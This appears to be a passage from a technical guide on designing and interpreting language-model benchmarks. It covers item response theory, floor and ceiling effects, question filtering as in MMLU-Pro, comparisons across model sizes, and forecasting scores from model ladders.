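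The information formula explains this. On a four-option question, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises the information from 0.15 to 0.60 for a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty. For a model two units above that difficulty, it lowers the information from 0.076 to 0.053, because the model becomes almost certain to answer correctly. A steep question separates models well near its difficulty but hardly at all elsewhere. The success of information-based selection fits this explanation, but 21 pairs are a small sample, and human ratings reflect style as well as ability.

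### Can researchers estimate these properties reliably?

Designers of human tests often have answers from thousands of people, while researchers who study AI benchmarks may have answers from a few dozen models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in a question's estimated difficulty and discrimination falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but does not increase the number of models.

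Small samples particularly distort the estimates for questions that seem to discriminate best. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They split the models in half, found the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination, because many had reached the top partly by luck. Adding a statistical assumption that very high discrimination is unlikely raised the figure to 68%.

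The calculations also treat models as independent test-takers, although many share training data or descend from the same base model. If 20 versions of one model all miss a question, that is much weaker evidence that the question is hard than if 20 unrelated models miss it. Takayama and Shimizu's 6,500 leaderboard entries therefore provide far less evidence than 6,500 unrelated models would. Hofmann and colleagues left out fine-tuned and merged models for this reason, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks* excluded models whose results were too similar. *Fantastic Bugs* found that adding models from more developers made it easier to detect faulty questions, and it recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

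### One ability or several?

All the versions described here give each model a single ability, which can hide a real decline. Amber-6.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell during training, but its estimated ability rose when Hofmann and colleagues fitted one scale to all six benchmarks. The fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions on which results followed the general trend. Hofmann and colleagues therefore used a separate scale for each benchmark.

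Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the differences between models across their eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test that penalises them for refusing harmless ones. Even a dominant factor may not be a skill. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main factor behind benchmark scores appears to be largely a stand-in for model size. These problems matter most when researchers put many benchmarks on one scale, but a single test can also mix abilities, as MMLU does with law and mathematics.

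### Do guessing parameters help?

Hofmann and colleagues' two-parameter model has no guessing parameter, although most of their tests are multiple-choice, so it predicts that a very weak language model will score close to 0% rather than at chance. Adding a guessing parameter could correct this, but it would also have to be estimated from limited data.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found little benefit from adding a guessing parameter for safety tests. It improved AIC on only one of the eight benchmarks and never improved BIC; both measure how well a statistical model fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. But they scored written responses as safe or unsafe, and the language models were not choosing from a fixed number of options. The parameter therefore had no particular chance level to capture, so this result is weak evidence about multiple-choice tests.

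In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter versions of item response theory to the answers of 103 language models on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with a separate fit for each of seven languages and six subject areas. The three-parameter version fitted most of these data sets best but was the worst at choosing questions. They used each version to select the more informative half of the questions, then compared how that half and the full set ranked language models that had not been used in the fit. The median correlation between the two rankings was 1.00 for the one-parameter version, 0.83 for the two-parameter version and 0.69 for the three-parameter version, which was about the same as for randomly chosen questions.

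Each fit covered only about 67 questions, and noise in the extra parameters can easily lead to a poor choice of questions. The comparison also favours the simplest model, because accuracy on the full test gives every question the same weight. A guessing parameter can therefore describe multiple-choice results better without helping to pick questions.

### Do the estimates carry over to other languages?

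Dhar and colleagues also checked whether questions keep their properties in translation. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if the questions rank in the same order in every language and would be about 0.14 if the orders in the seven languages were unrelated. Across the subject areas of Global MMLU, W was 0.51 to 0.66 for difficulty in the one-parameter model. In the three-parameter model, it was 0.37 to 0.55 for guessing and only 0.17 to 0.28 for discrimination, so a question that separates models well in English may do so poorly in Swahili.

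When the researchers chose questions in one language and used them in another, the one-parameter model again did best, with a median rank correlation of 0.88, against 0.73 for the three-parameter model. Choosing questions by the language models' average accuracy, without item response theory, did as well as the one-parameter model.

The difficulty of an individual question can change with the language it is asked in. In one study, about 32% of the Global MMLU questions tested were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. For Swahili, the figure was 69%. The models in this study all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for larger ones.

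## How do designers check a new benchmark across model sizes?

Designers can find a benchmark's floor and ceiling before releasing it by testing it on models of increasing size. This check has five steps.

1. Choose five or more models that span the range of ability the test should cover, preferably from one family.
2. Compare the weakest model's score with chance.
3. See whether scores rise with size.
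4. Compare the gaps between neighbouring models with the sampling error.
5. Compare the best score with the estimated ceiling.

In the first step, size is only a stand-in for ability, and the ability of models of a given size rises quickly. In 2020, a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters scored at chance on MMLU. *STEM* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 52.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. Designers who pick their smallest model by its number of parameters may therefore not test any model weak enough to reveal a floor effect.

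### A worked example

Suppose a new test has 500 four-option questions, and six models from one family score between 27% and 88%. The last column of the table shows how far apart two scores must be to differ significantly at the 95% level, if we treat the scores as independent.

| Model | Score | Gap to the next smaller model | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 27% | | |
| 2 | 36% | 9 points | 5.7 points |
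| 3 | 49% | 13 points | 6.1 points |
| 4 | 58% | 9 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 | 71% | 13 points | 5.9 points |
| 6 (largest) | 88% | 17 points | 4.9 points |

A blind guesser's score on this test has a standard error of 1.9 points. The designers only want to know whether model 1 beats chance, so they can use a one-sided test. The threshold is then 1.645 standard errors above 25%, or about 28.2%. Model 1 falls short of that and may be guessing. With about 1,270 questions, a score of 27% would have been enough. Before concluding that the model knows nothing, the designers should try the cloze format.

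The scores rise at every step, and every gap, including the one between models 1 and 2, is larger than the minimum needed to separate the two models. However, the test could not separate model 1 from anything weaker.

Suppose an audit of the answer key puts the ceiling at 95%. Model 6 misses 60 questions, but about 25 of them are out of reach for any model, so only the other 35 can separate it from better models. The next model would need about 91.7% to be significantly better, and the one after that about 94.8%, so two more significant improvements would barely fit under the ceiling. But for an 80% chance of detecting the first improvement, the next model's true accuracy would have to be about 93.2%. That would leave less than 2 points below the ceiling, too little for a second improvement that the test could reliably detect. The test works for models 2 to 6 but will soon need harder questions.

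Such a calculation should use the number of independent questions. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) generated a multiple-choice test on teaching, dietetics and caregiving. To check whether its questions separate strong models from weak ones, they used 2,400 questions, made up of 600 scenarios in four versions each. If results on the four versions had a correlation of 0.5, the 2,400 questions would carry about as much information as 960 independent ones.

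Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that a model's score typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU, and in one case by 11, compared with about 2 points on MMLU-Pro. Designers should therefore repeat the check with several prompts, particularly if some gaps are only just significant.

### The same check on a real family

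Hu and colleagues' list covers eight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Their GPQA scores, from the smallest model to the largest, are 26.8%, 28.3%, 36.9%, 44.4%, 39.9%, 43.9%, 49.5% and 47.5%. The score falls at two of the seven steps up in size, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the questions.

Sampling error is a simpler explanation. The percentages match a test of 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond. On a test that short, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters would have to differ by 9.7 points for the difference to be significant, but they differ by 4.5. The two smallest models also score below the 30.1% needed to be significantly better than chance. On MMLU, which is about 70 times as long, the same eight models score in order of size.

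### Must more training raise the score?

In 2024, the software company Databricks ran this kind of check on its Mosaic Evaluation Gauntlet, a collection of 39 public benchmarks. Its researchers trained five models with 3 billion parameters each, on amounts of text ranging from 20 tokens per parameter (60 billion tokens) to 500 (1.5 trillion). They then checked which benchmarks ranked the models by amount of training, and sorted the benchmarks into four groups.

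| Result | What Databricks did with the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scores rose with training for any number of solved examples | Kept them |
| Scores rose only with certain numbers of solved examples | Kept them and fixed the number |
| Scores did not rise steadily, and sometimes fell | Removed them |
| Scores were no better than guessing | Kept them, with a warning |

MMLU was in the last group. Databricks kept the benchmark, although it added noise to the overall score, because the company wanted its models to score better on it. The result is a poor guide to small models now, because Qwen3-1.7B, with just over half as many parameters, scores 62.6%.

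Five models will fall in the right order by luck once in 120 times, so a benchmark would rarely pass by luck, even among 39. But testing each benchmark with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt gives it several chances to pass by luck. On the StrategyQA task from BIG-Bench, scores rose with training when the prompt contained no solved examples and tended to fall when it contained one. A designer who picks the better setting after seeing the results should confirm that choice on other models.

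The rule can also reject good tests. Suppose each of the four steps up in model size truly adds 2 percentage points on a test of 500 questions, with scores near 50%. If the errors are independent, any two neighbouring models will be in the right order about 74% of the time, but all five will be in order less than 30% of the time. Looking at the overall trend is better than requiring a rise at every step.

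A more basic problem is that Databricks's rule assumes the link between compute and ability is more trustworthy than any single benchmark. This is reasonable for general knowledge, but some qualities may not improve with training. Amber-6.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell during training, and the model may actually have become more likely to repeat common misconceptions. If so, a designer who removed the test because of the falling scores would discard a correct result. Databricks accepts that its decisions would be misguided in such a case, and notes that it tested only a limited range of models.

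The rule also makes later evidence circular. If developers keep only the benchmarks on which scores rise with compute, those rising scores can't show that abilities in general rise with compute.

Databricks suggests three causes for the poorly behaved benchmarks: uneven answer keys, questions that repeat with small variations, and questions on which experts disagree. Designers can check for all three without using the models' scores. If they find none, they should seriously consider that the larger models may be worse at the task.

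### How MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder

When the check shows that the best models already score near the maximum, designers can remove easy questions, add harder ones or increase the number of options. Wang and colleagues did all three for MMLU-Pro.

To build MMLU-Pro, designers first gave 13,937 MMLU questions to eight open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. They then added university-level problems from a science website and two existing collections, and had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options so that each question had ten options.

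Some of the options marked as wrong were right. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged suspicious options, and experts reviewed them and found 1,953 such errors in the questions from MMLU alone. After the experts deleted these options, 83% of the 12,032 questions still had ten options, and the average was 9.47. Random guessing would therefore score about 11% rather than 10%.

Four models that scored between 78% and 82% on MMLU were spread across about 10 points on the newer MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, which left at most 27 points for later models to gain. Artificial Analysis has since measured a score of 89.8%, about 17 points higher.

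MMLU-Pro also measures a different mix of abilities from MMLU. The filter removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, and most of the added problems were scientific. As a result, mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering make up 39% of MMLU-Pro, compared with 15% of MMLU. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its score rose by 19 points on MMLU-Pro and by less than 2 on MMLU. A model that does relatively well on MMLU-Pro may be better at calculation without knowing more.

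### Filtering against particular models

A filter of this kind makes the models used in it look weaker than they are. Suppose that eight models answer equally hard questions, and each has an independent 60% chance of getting any question right. Removing every question that more than four of them get right would remove 59% of the test. The eight models would average only 43% on the remaining questions, because the filter keeps those on which they were unlucky. A ninth model of the same ability that was not used in the filtering would still score about 60%.

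Real questions differ in difficulty, so the ninth model's score would fall too, but probably by less. Wang and colleagues' results may show this. Their eight filter models included Gemma-7B but not Llama-3-8B. Without written reasoning, Gemma-7B scored 66.0% on MMLU and Llama-3-8B scored 66.6%. On MMLU-Pro they scored 27.0% and 31.5%, so the gap grew from 0.6 points to 4.5. Filter bias would widen the gap, but Llama-3-8B may simply be better at the harder questions.

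This matters little for comparisons between models far stronger than the eight filter models, but more when the filter models are among the leading ones. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes how the designers of BIG-Bench Extra Hard tried out tasks on two Gemini models, then replaced the tasks these models solved easily or made them harder. A comparison between those Gemini models and a rival on the finished test would favour the rival. Designers can avoid this bias by leaving the filter models out of the ranking, and can reduce it by using filter models from many developers.

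Filtering out easy questions also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that knows the subject will be marked wrong on them. Among the 8,051 MMLU questions left after the filter, Wang and colleagues' reviewers found 350 wrong answers and 385 unsuitable questions, about 9% of the set. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, though the two teams counted somewhat different faults. Expert review should therefore come after the filter, when there are also fewer questions to check.

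### Removing only what every model gets right

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, used a more cautious rule, treating a question as easy only if all seven filter models answered it correctly with confidence above 0.8. They kept a random tenth of the easy questions in case a future model got worse at them, and removed the rest. They also removed questions that all seven models could answer from the options alone, and thinned out groups of very similar questions.

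Gupta and colleagues cut MMLU from 14,042 questions to 8,000 and ARC from 3,530 to 1,097. The rankings of 29 models hardly changed. Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 84.1% to 74.3%, and the researchers conclude that the test might not be saturated yet.

Filtering out questions that both models answer correctly lowers scores and makes a test cheaper to run, but it doesn't make the test better at telling the models apart. Qwen2-72B led Llama-3.1-70B by 1.8 points on the full test and 2.9 on the filtered one, but its lead in questions fell from about 253 to 232. The lead in points grew because removing questions that both models got right made the test shorter without affecting the paired comparison.

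The result depends somewhat on how many models do the filtering. With four filter models instead of seven, the method removed about 50% of MMLU rather than 43%, because fewer models had to agree. Gupta and colleagues also tried without success to remove questions with wrong answer keys, and they warn that such questions may make up a larger share of the filtered test.

### When a small model succeeds and a larger one fails

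Designers can also look for individual questions that a smaller model answers correctly and a larger one in the same family gets wrong. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, call this an inversion. They tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks, compared every pair of sizes within each family, and turned the share of inversions into a score:

alignment = exp(−12 × inversion rate)

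A benchmark with no inversions scores 1. Qian and colleagues regard a score above 0.6 as good and one below 0.4 as a sign of serious problems.

These limits are too strict for tests with few options, because guessing alone causes inversions. In the worked example, models 3 and 4 scored 49% and 58%. By the simple guessing model, the larger one guesses on 56% of the questions. If it knows everything the smaller one knows, the smaller one also guesses on these questions, and it is right while the larger one is wrong 0.75 × 0.25 = 19% of the time. The inversion rate is then about 10.5% and the alignment score is 0.28, so a faultless test would appear to have serious problems. With four options, a faultless test reaches an alignment score of 0.6 only if the larger model scores at least 83%.

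A test can also get a perfect alignment score because it is too hard. The two Llama 3.1 models have an alignment of 1.00 on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest without answer options. The smaller model solved none of the problems, so it could not beat the larger one on any of them.

Hu and colleagues applied a stricter rule to the eight Qwen3 models. A question passes if every model below a certain size gets it wrong and every model of that size or larger gets it right. They found that 66% of GPQA questions, 48% of MMLU-Pro questions and 38% of MMLU questions broke this rule, and took it as a sign that models had memorised some answers. But a four-option question would break the rule 85% of the time if all eight models guessed blindly. The rate was lowest, at 13%, on GSM8K, which has no options to guess from. It was 42% on MATH, which also has no options, so guessing is not the whole explanation.

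Low alignment can also come from how researchers ran the test. Social IQa, which has three options per question, had alignment scores between 0.20 and 0.27 in all four families, and Qian and colleagues attribute this to its design. But Qwen2.5-72B answered only 52.8% of its questions correctly in their study, while the much weaker OLMo-7B-0424 got 76.1% in Gu and colleagues' results. The cause may have been the prompt or the marking. For MMLU-Pro, the main results give an alignment of 0.36, but the four families' scores lie between 0.51 and 0.57, so 0.36 is probably a mistake.

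Qian and colleagues use two more measures. One is the average rank correlation between a benchmark and others in the same field. The other measures how far apart the models' scores are:

discriminability = (standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

The invented test gets about 0.4, the level they regard as good. But the formula ignores the number of questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, yet it gets 0.74 and the best overall rating of the 15 benchmarks. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a one-problem lead counts as a meaningful difference. Dividing by the mean also favours tests on which most models score close to zero.

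Finally, they used discriminability and alignment to select about 35% of the questions. Model rankings on the selected questions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those on the full benchmarks, compared with an average of 0.91 for random selections of the same size. Inversions are more useful for finding questions that a person should inspect than for automatically deciding which ones to keep.

### Would open answers leave more headroom?

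Designers can also remove the options and ask for a written answer. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) tested 50 models on 100 four-option questions about actuarial science. Most of these models also answered 100 open questions, which another language model marked. Four models tied for the best score with options, 98%, while the best score without options was 87%. No model could do significantly better than 98% on 100 questions, but 87% leaves room for improvement.

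Guessing explains only a small part of the difference. A model that can answer 87% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score about 90% with four options. Options can help in other ways, for instance by revealing a calculation error when the result is not among them.

However, the two sets contained different questions. All the open ones required calculation, compared with 46 of the multiple-choice ones. Schmidt had also selected the multiple-choice questions as the hardest half of a set of 200, based on the same models' results, which should have lowered the multiple-choice scores. Some weaker models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the open questions, perhaps because the marking was lenient. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 11-point difference at the top comes from the format.

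Even if open answers lower the best scores, they may not keep the test useful for longer, since Akhtar and colleagues found that open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Open answers also introduce marking errors, which can lower the ceiling just as a faulty answer key does. Designers could check whether removing the options is worthwhile by giving the same models the same questions in both formats and comparing how many pairs of models each version separates.

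## How should scores across sizes and model families be read?

Within the same model family, scores can rise sharply with size on one test and barely change on another. For the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team tested base models from several families with the same software and settings. The table gives the team's results for Google's Gemma 3.

| Gemma 3 model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
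|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 26.3% | 9.7% | 24.7% |
| 4 billion | 59.5% | 29.2% | 24.2% |
| 12 billion | 73.9% | 44.9% | 31.3% |
| 27 billion | 78.7% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

The smallest Gemma 3 model is at the floor of all three tests. MMLU scores rise by 33 points from the smallest size to the second, but by only 5 points from the third to the fourth. MMLU-Pro scores rise more evenly, and GPQA scores stay close to chance at every size. The 12-billion-parameter model just passes the 30.1% needed to beat guessing on GPQA's 198 questions, but if four models guessed at random, at least one would pass that mark almost a fifth of the time. Someone who saw only the GPQA scores might conclude that the larger Gemma 3 models were no better than the smaller ones.

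Google's own figures in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) show a similar pattern, except that the 4-billion-parameter base model scores 15.0% on GPQA Diamond, far below chance. The two larger models score 25.4% and 24.3%. One possible reason is that the smallest model often failed to give a valid answer, which counts as wrong. If so, the 10-point rise to the next size shows that the larger model finishes its answers more often, and is not evidence that it knows more science.

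The next generation of models scores toward the upper end of the same tests. These scores come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering ("thinking mode").

| Gemma 4 model | Parameters | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion | 60.0% | 43.4% |
| E4B | 4.5 billion | 69.4% | 58.6% |
| 12B | 12 billion | 77.2% | 78.8% |
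| 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| 31B | 31 billion | 85.2% | 84.3% |

Scores now rise more on GPQA Diamond than on MMLU-Pro between the small models, but less between the large ones. The 12B and 31B models differ by 5.5 points on GPQA Diamond. If each model answered every question once, the difference would have to be about 7.6 points to be significant. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so a difference of about 1 point is enough, and all four steps from one model size to the next are significant.

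### Equal gains in score are not equal gains in ability

On GPQA Diamond, the score difference between E4B and 12B is ten times as large as the difference between 26B-A4B and 31B. On MMLU-Pro, it is three times as large. Both ratios compare the same four models, so at most one can describe how much their ability changed, and there is no reason to assume that either does.

GPQA Diamond apparently has many questions whose difficulty falls between the levels of E4B and 12B, and few that separate the top models. Its scores therefore rank the models, within sampling error, but don't measure how far apart they are in ability. A flattening curve on one test is weak evidence that progress is slowing, particularly if scores on a harder test are still rising.

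### Size is not training compute

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. By that count, it is smaller than E4B, which has 4.5 billion "effective" parameters, yet it scores 13 points higher on MMLU-Pro. E4B's size is also hard to count, because the effective figure excludes several billion parameters that store information about individual tokens.

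Training compute for a mixture-of-experts model depends on the number of parameters it uses per token, not on the total. Qwen3 models were all trained on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, Qwen3-14B took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, took about a fifth of that. The two base models score 81.1% and 81.4% on MMLU. Because their designs differ, these similar scores don't show that doubling total parameters or using five times the compute adds almost nothing.

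Compute can also be hard to assign to one model. After pretraining, the Qwen team trained its smaller models to imitate the larger ones. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full procedure and gave better results. Part of a small model's score therefore comes from compute used to train a larger one. A ladder of base models avoids this problem.

### When a ladder flattens or falls

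Gu and colleagues report that, in the cloze format, Llama2-7B scored 74.2% on CommonsenseQA and Llama2-13B scored 74.0%. With 1,221 questions, and treating the scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change from the smaller model to the larger runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3.3, so the larger model may be slightly better, slightly worse or the same. As with the two GPT-OSS models that finished one question apart, nearly equal scores can mean that the test had too few questions to detect a small gain.

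Scores show a real plateau only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out any meaningful gain. Even then, the plateau may come from the test or its format rather than the models. Llama2-13B beats Llama2-7B by 9.6 points on MMLU, so it is clearly more able. CommonsenseQA also had room for higher scores, since OLMo-7B-0424 reached 85.8% on it with lettered options.

Scores sometimes fall as models get larger for a reason other than noise. Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger models reliably do worse on a task. For example, a four-option question might ask which material is *not* a metal and list three metals among the options. A very small model guesses and is right a quarter of the time. A larger one recognises metals but overlooks the "not", so it picks a metal and scores close to zero. A still larger model reads the question properly and gets it right.

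Testing only up to the middle model would show only the fall in scores. This happened with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest that produced eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. When Google researchers later tested even larger models, scores still fell with size on only four of the tasks, and on six they fell and then rose. Readers therefore can't safely assume that falling scores will keep falling in models larger than those tested.

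The wrong answers can help distinguish inverse scaling from noise. A fall of a few points is more likely to be chance if the larger models' wrong answers are scattered than if they converge on one option. A fall that recurs in several model families is also less likely to be chance.

### Why do newer small models pass older large ones?

MMLU scores from Gu and colleagues' 2024 tests show how quickly the link between size and score changes.

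| Model | Released | Format | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 2023 | Cloze | 37.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 2023 | Lettered | 46.2% |
| Llama2-13B | 2023 | Lettered | 55.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 2024 | Lettered | 66.6% |

Llama3-8B scores almost 11 points higher than Llama2-13B despite having fewer parameters. The first row is not directly comparable with the others because Pythia-6.7B scores at chance when it has to answer with letters.

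The Qwen team also measured 66.6% for Llama3-8B, so its later results probably fit on the same scale. Qwen3-4B, with half as many parameters as Llama3-8B, scored 73.0%, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 62.6%, well above Llama2-13B. The pattern continues on MMLU-Pro, for which *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), a study of how groups of AI models reach agreement, lists developer-reported scores of 82.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 69.0% for Qwen2.5-32B.

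Part of the explanation is that the newer models have few parameters but used more training compute. Pythia-6.7B trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Even Qwen3-0.6B used about ten times as much compute, because it trained on over a hundred times as much text. Better data may also have helped. The Qwen team used other models to write extra training text and to label more than 30 trillion tokens by subject and educational value.

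Differences in testing can add to the gap. The 69.0% for Qwen2.5-32B is for the instruction-tuned model, while the Qwen team measured 55.1% for the base model. Thinking mode also raises scores, since it lets a model do more calculation before it answers. Google describes Gemma 4 E2B as roughly matching Gemma 3 27B, which has about ten times as many parameters and no thinking mode. The match is closer on GPQA Diamond, where the small model leads by 1 point, than on MMLU-Pro, where it trails by 7.6.

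The newer models may also score higher because their training text contained the test questions (contamination) or gave them more practice at answering multiple-choice questions.

### How much is practice with the format?

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried to separate these explanations. They call practice of this kind "training on the test task". Some developers, for example, put question-and-answer data into pretraining, and others choose training text by how much it improves benchmark scores. Unlike contamination, this involves no questions from the test itself, and the researchers do not consider it cheating.

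The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when such practices began to appear in technical reports. They then fitted the equation

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here C is training compute, and c is the point at which scores rise above the floor. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

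Next they trained every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests and trained each model on the full set three times. Many of the older models rose from chance to well above it, while the newer ones gained little. Afterwards, θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either test.

This could have been a side effect of the extra training, so the researchers tried to produce the gap deliberately. They gave copies of the older models practice, and these copies outscored the unpractised originals by slightly more than the newer models had. The lead disappeared after both groups received the same further practice.

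They also changed the question format. In the cloze format, newer models had no significant lead on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag, but with lettered options they led on all three by similar amounts. Memorised answers should also help a model in the cloze format, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the average gap. It could still have raised the scores of individual models.

The adjustment also changed comparisons between families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at every level of compute, and all the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU. After all three families had the same practice, they followed nearly the same curve. Across all 56 models, the average change in MMLU rank was 4.8 places and the largest was 16.

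Newer models can still know more than older ones of the same size, because they were usually trained with much more compute, which the comparison holds constant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama3-8B and Llama2-70B used similar amounts of compute and performed about equally well. Llama3-8B therefore had several times the compute of Llama2-13B, and some of its 11-point lead in the table should reflect real knowledge. The average effect of 7 points can't simply be subtracted from the gap between two particular models.

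### Should every model practise before the test?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They took 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, making 1,464 copies in total. They then asked how well the benchmarks agreed on the models' ranking.

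Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its average rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs without practice and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It improved most for benchmarks like NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

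Practice also made the scores easier to summarize with a single factor, which was closely related to training compute. This factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before practice and 86% after it. Among the Qwen models alone, it accounted for 93% after practice.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The researchers left out six benchmarks because of problems during the extra training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a very small model will score below a very large one on almost any working test. Agreement on models of similar size is likely to be lower.

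Unlike an ordinary test, the method measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which matters to a company that plans to train the model further. The ordinary score, including any gains from practice, is more useful to someone who wants to use the model as it is. This choice rarely arises with closed models, because outsiders cannot retrain them in the same way.

### Predicting the next step of a ladder

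Developers want to know how a large model will score before they pay to train it. Extending the line of scores from smaller models works badly, since accuracy is flat at the floor, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, split the prediction into two steps. They trained 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters with four amounts of text for each size, and used them to predict the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% as much compute as training the two large ones.

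The first step predicts the loss on the correct answers, measured in bits-per-byte, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the model is trained on more text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. When the researchers used compute alone instead of model size (N) and amount of training text (D), the error in the predicted MMLU loss rose from 1.3% to 4.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.2% to 5.2% for the other model. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little can use equal compute and end up with different losses.

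The second step turns the loss into accuracy through an S-shaped curve. For MMLU in the cloze format, their fitted curve is

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

| Loss | Accuracy | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27.0% | |
| 1.2 | 30.2% | 3.2 points |
| 0.9 | 41.2% | 11.0 points |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 23.6 points |

The loss improves by 0.3 in each row, but the last improvement raises accuracy by seven times as much as the first.

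The predictions for MMLU were off by 0.6 and 0.3 points. For ARC-Challenge, the errors were 10.4 and 11.1 points, and the average error across eight tests was about 4 points. The method is therefore accurate enough for planning on some tests but not others. It also assumes that accuracy reaches 100% when the loss reaches zero, because the researchers added that point to their data. MMLU's real ceiling is lower because some of its questions are faulty, and this would matter more for predictions about much stronger models.

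### Why the floor ruins the prediction

All of these predictions used the cloze format, in which small models score above chance. With lettered options, small models score near chance, so their scores give almost no information about where the curve will start to rise.

Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(8(L − m)))

and that every small model has a loss of 1.3 or more. If m is 0.8, the best of them should score 26.3%. If m is 0.5, it should score 25.1%. A score near chance on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the data can't tell these curves apart. But for a large model with a loss of 0.7, the first curve predicts 77% and the second 38%. More small models of the same kind would hardly help. The developer needs at least a few results from the rising part of the curve.

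Bhagia and colleagues obtained such results from early checkpoints of the large models. For each model, lettered scores on all the tests began to rise at the same point in training, after about 70,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Using checkpoints from after this rise, they predicted final lettered MMLU scores to within 0.4 points. But they had to train one model about halfway and the other about a quarter of the way, which defeats much of the purpose of forecasting scores to save compute.

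Practice on multiple-choice questions can also lift models off the floor. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained older models on 64,000 such questions, MMLU scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations instead of 10²². A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. A forecast based on that line would apply to models that have had the same practice.

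### Putting different tests on one scale

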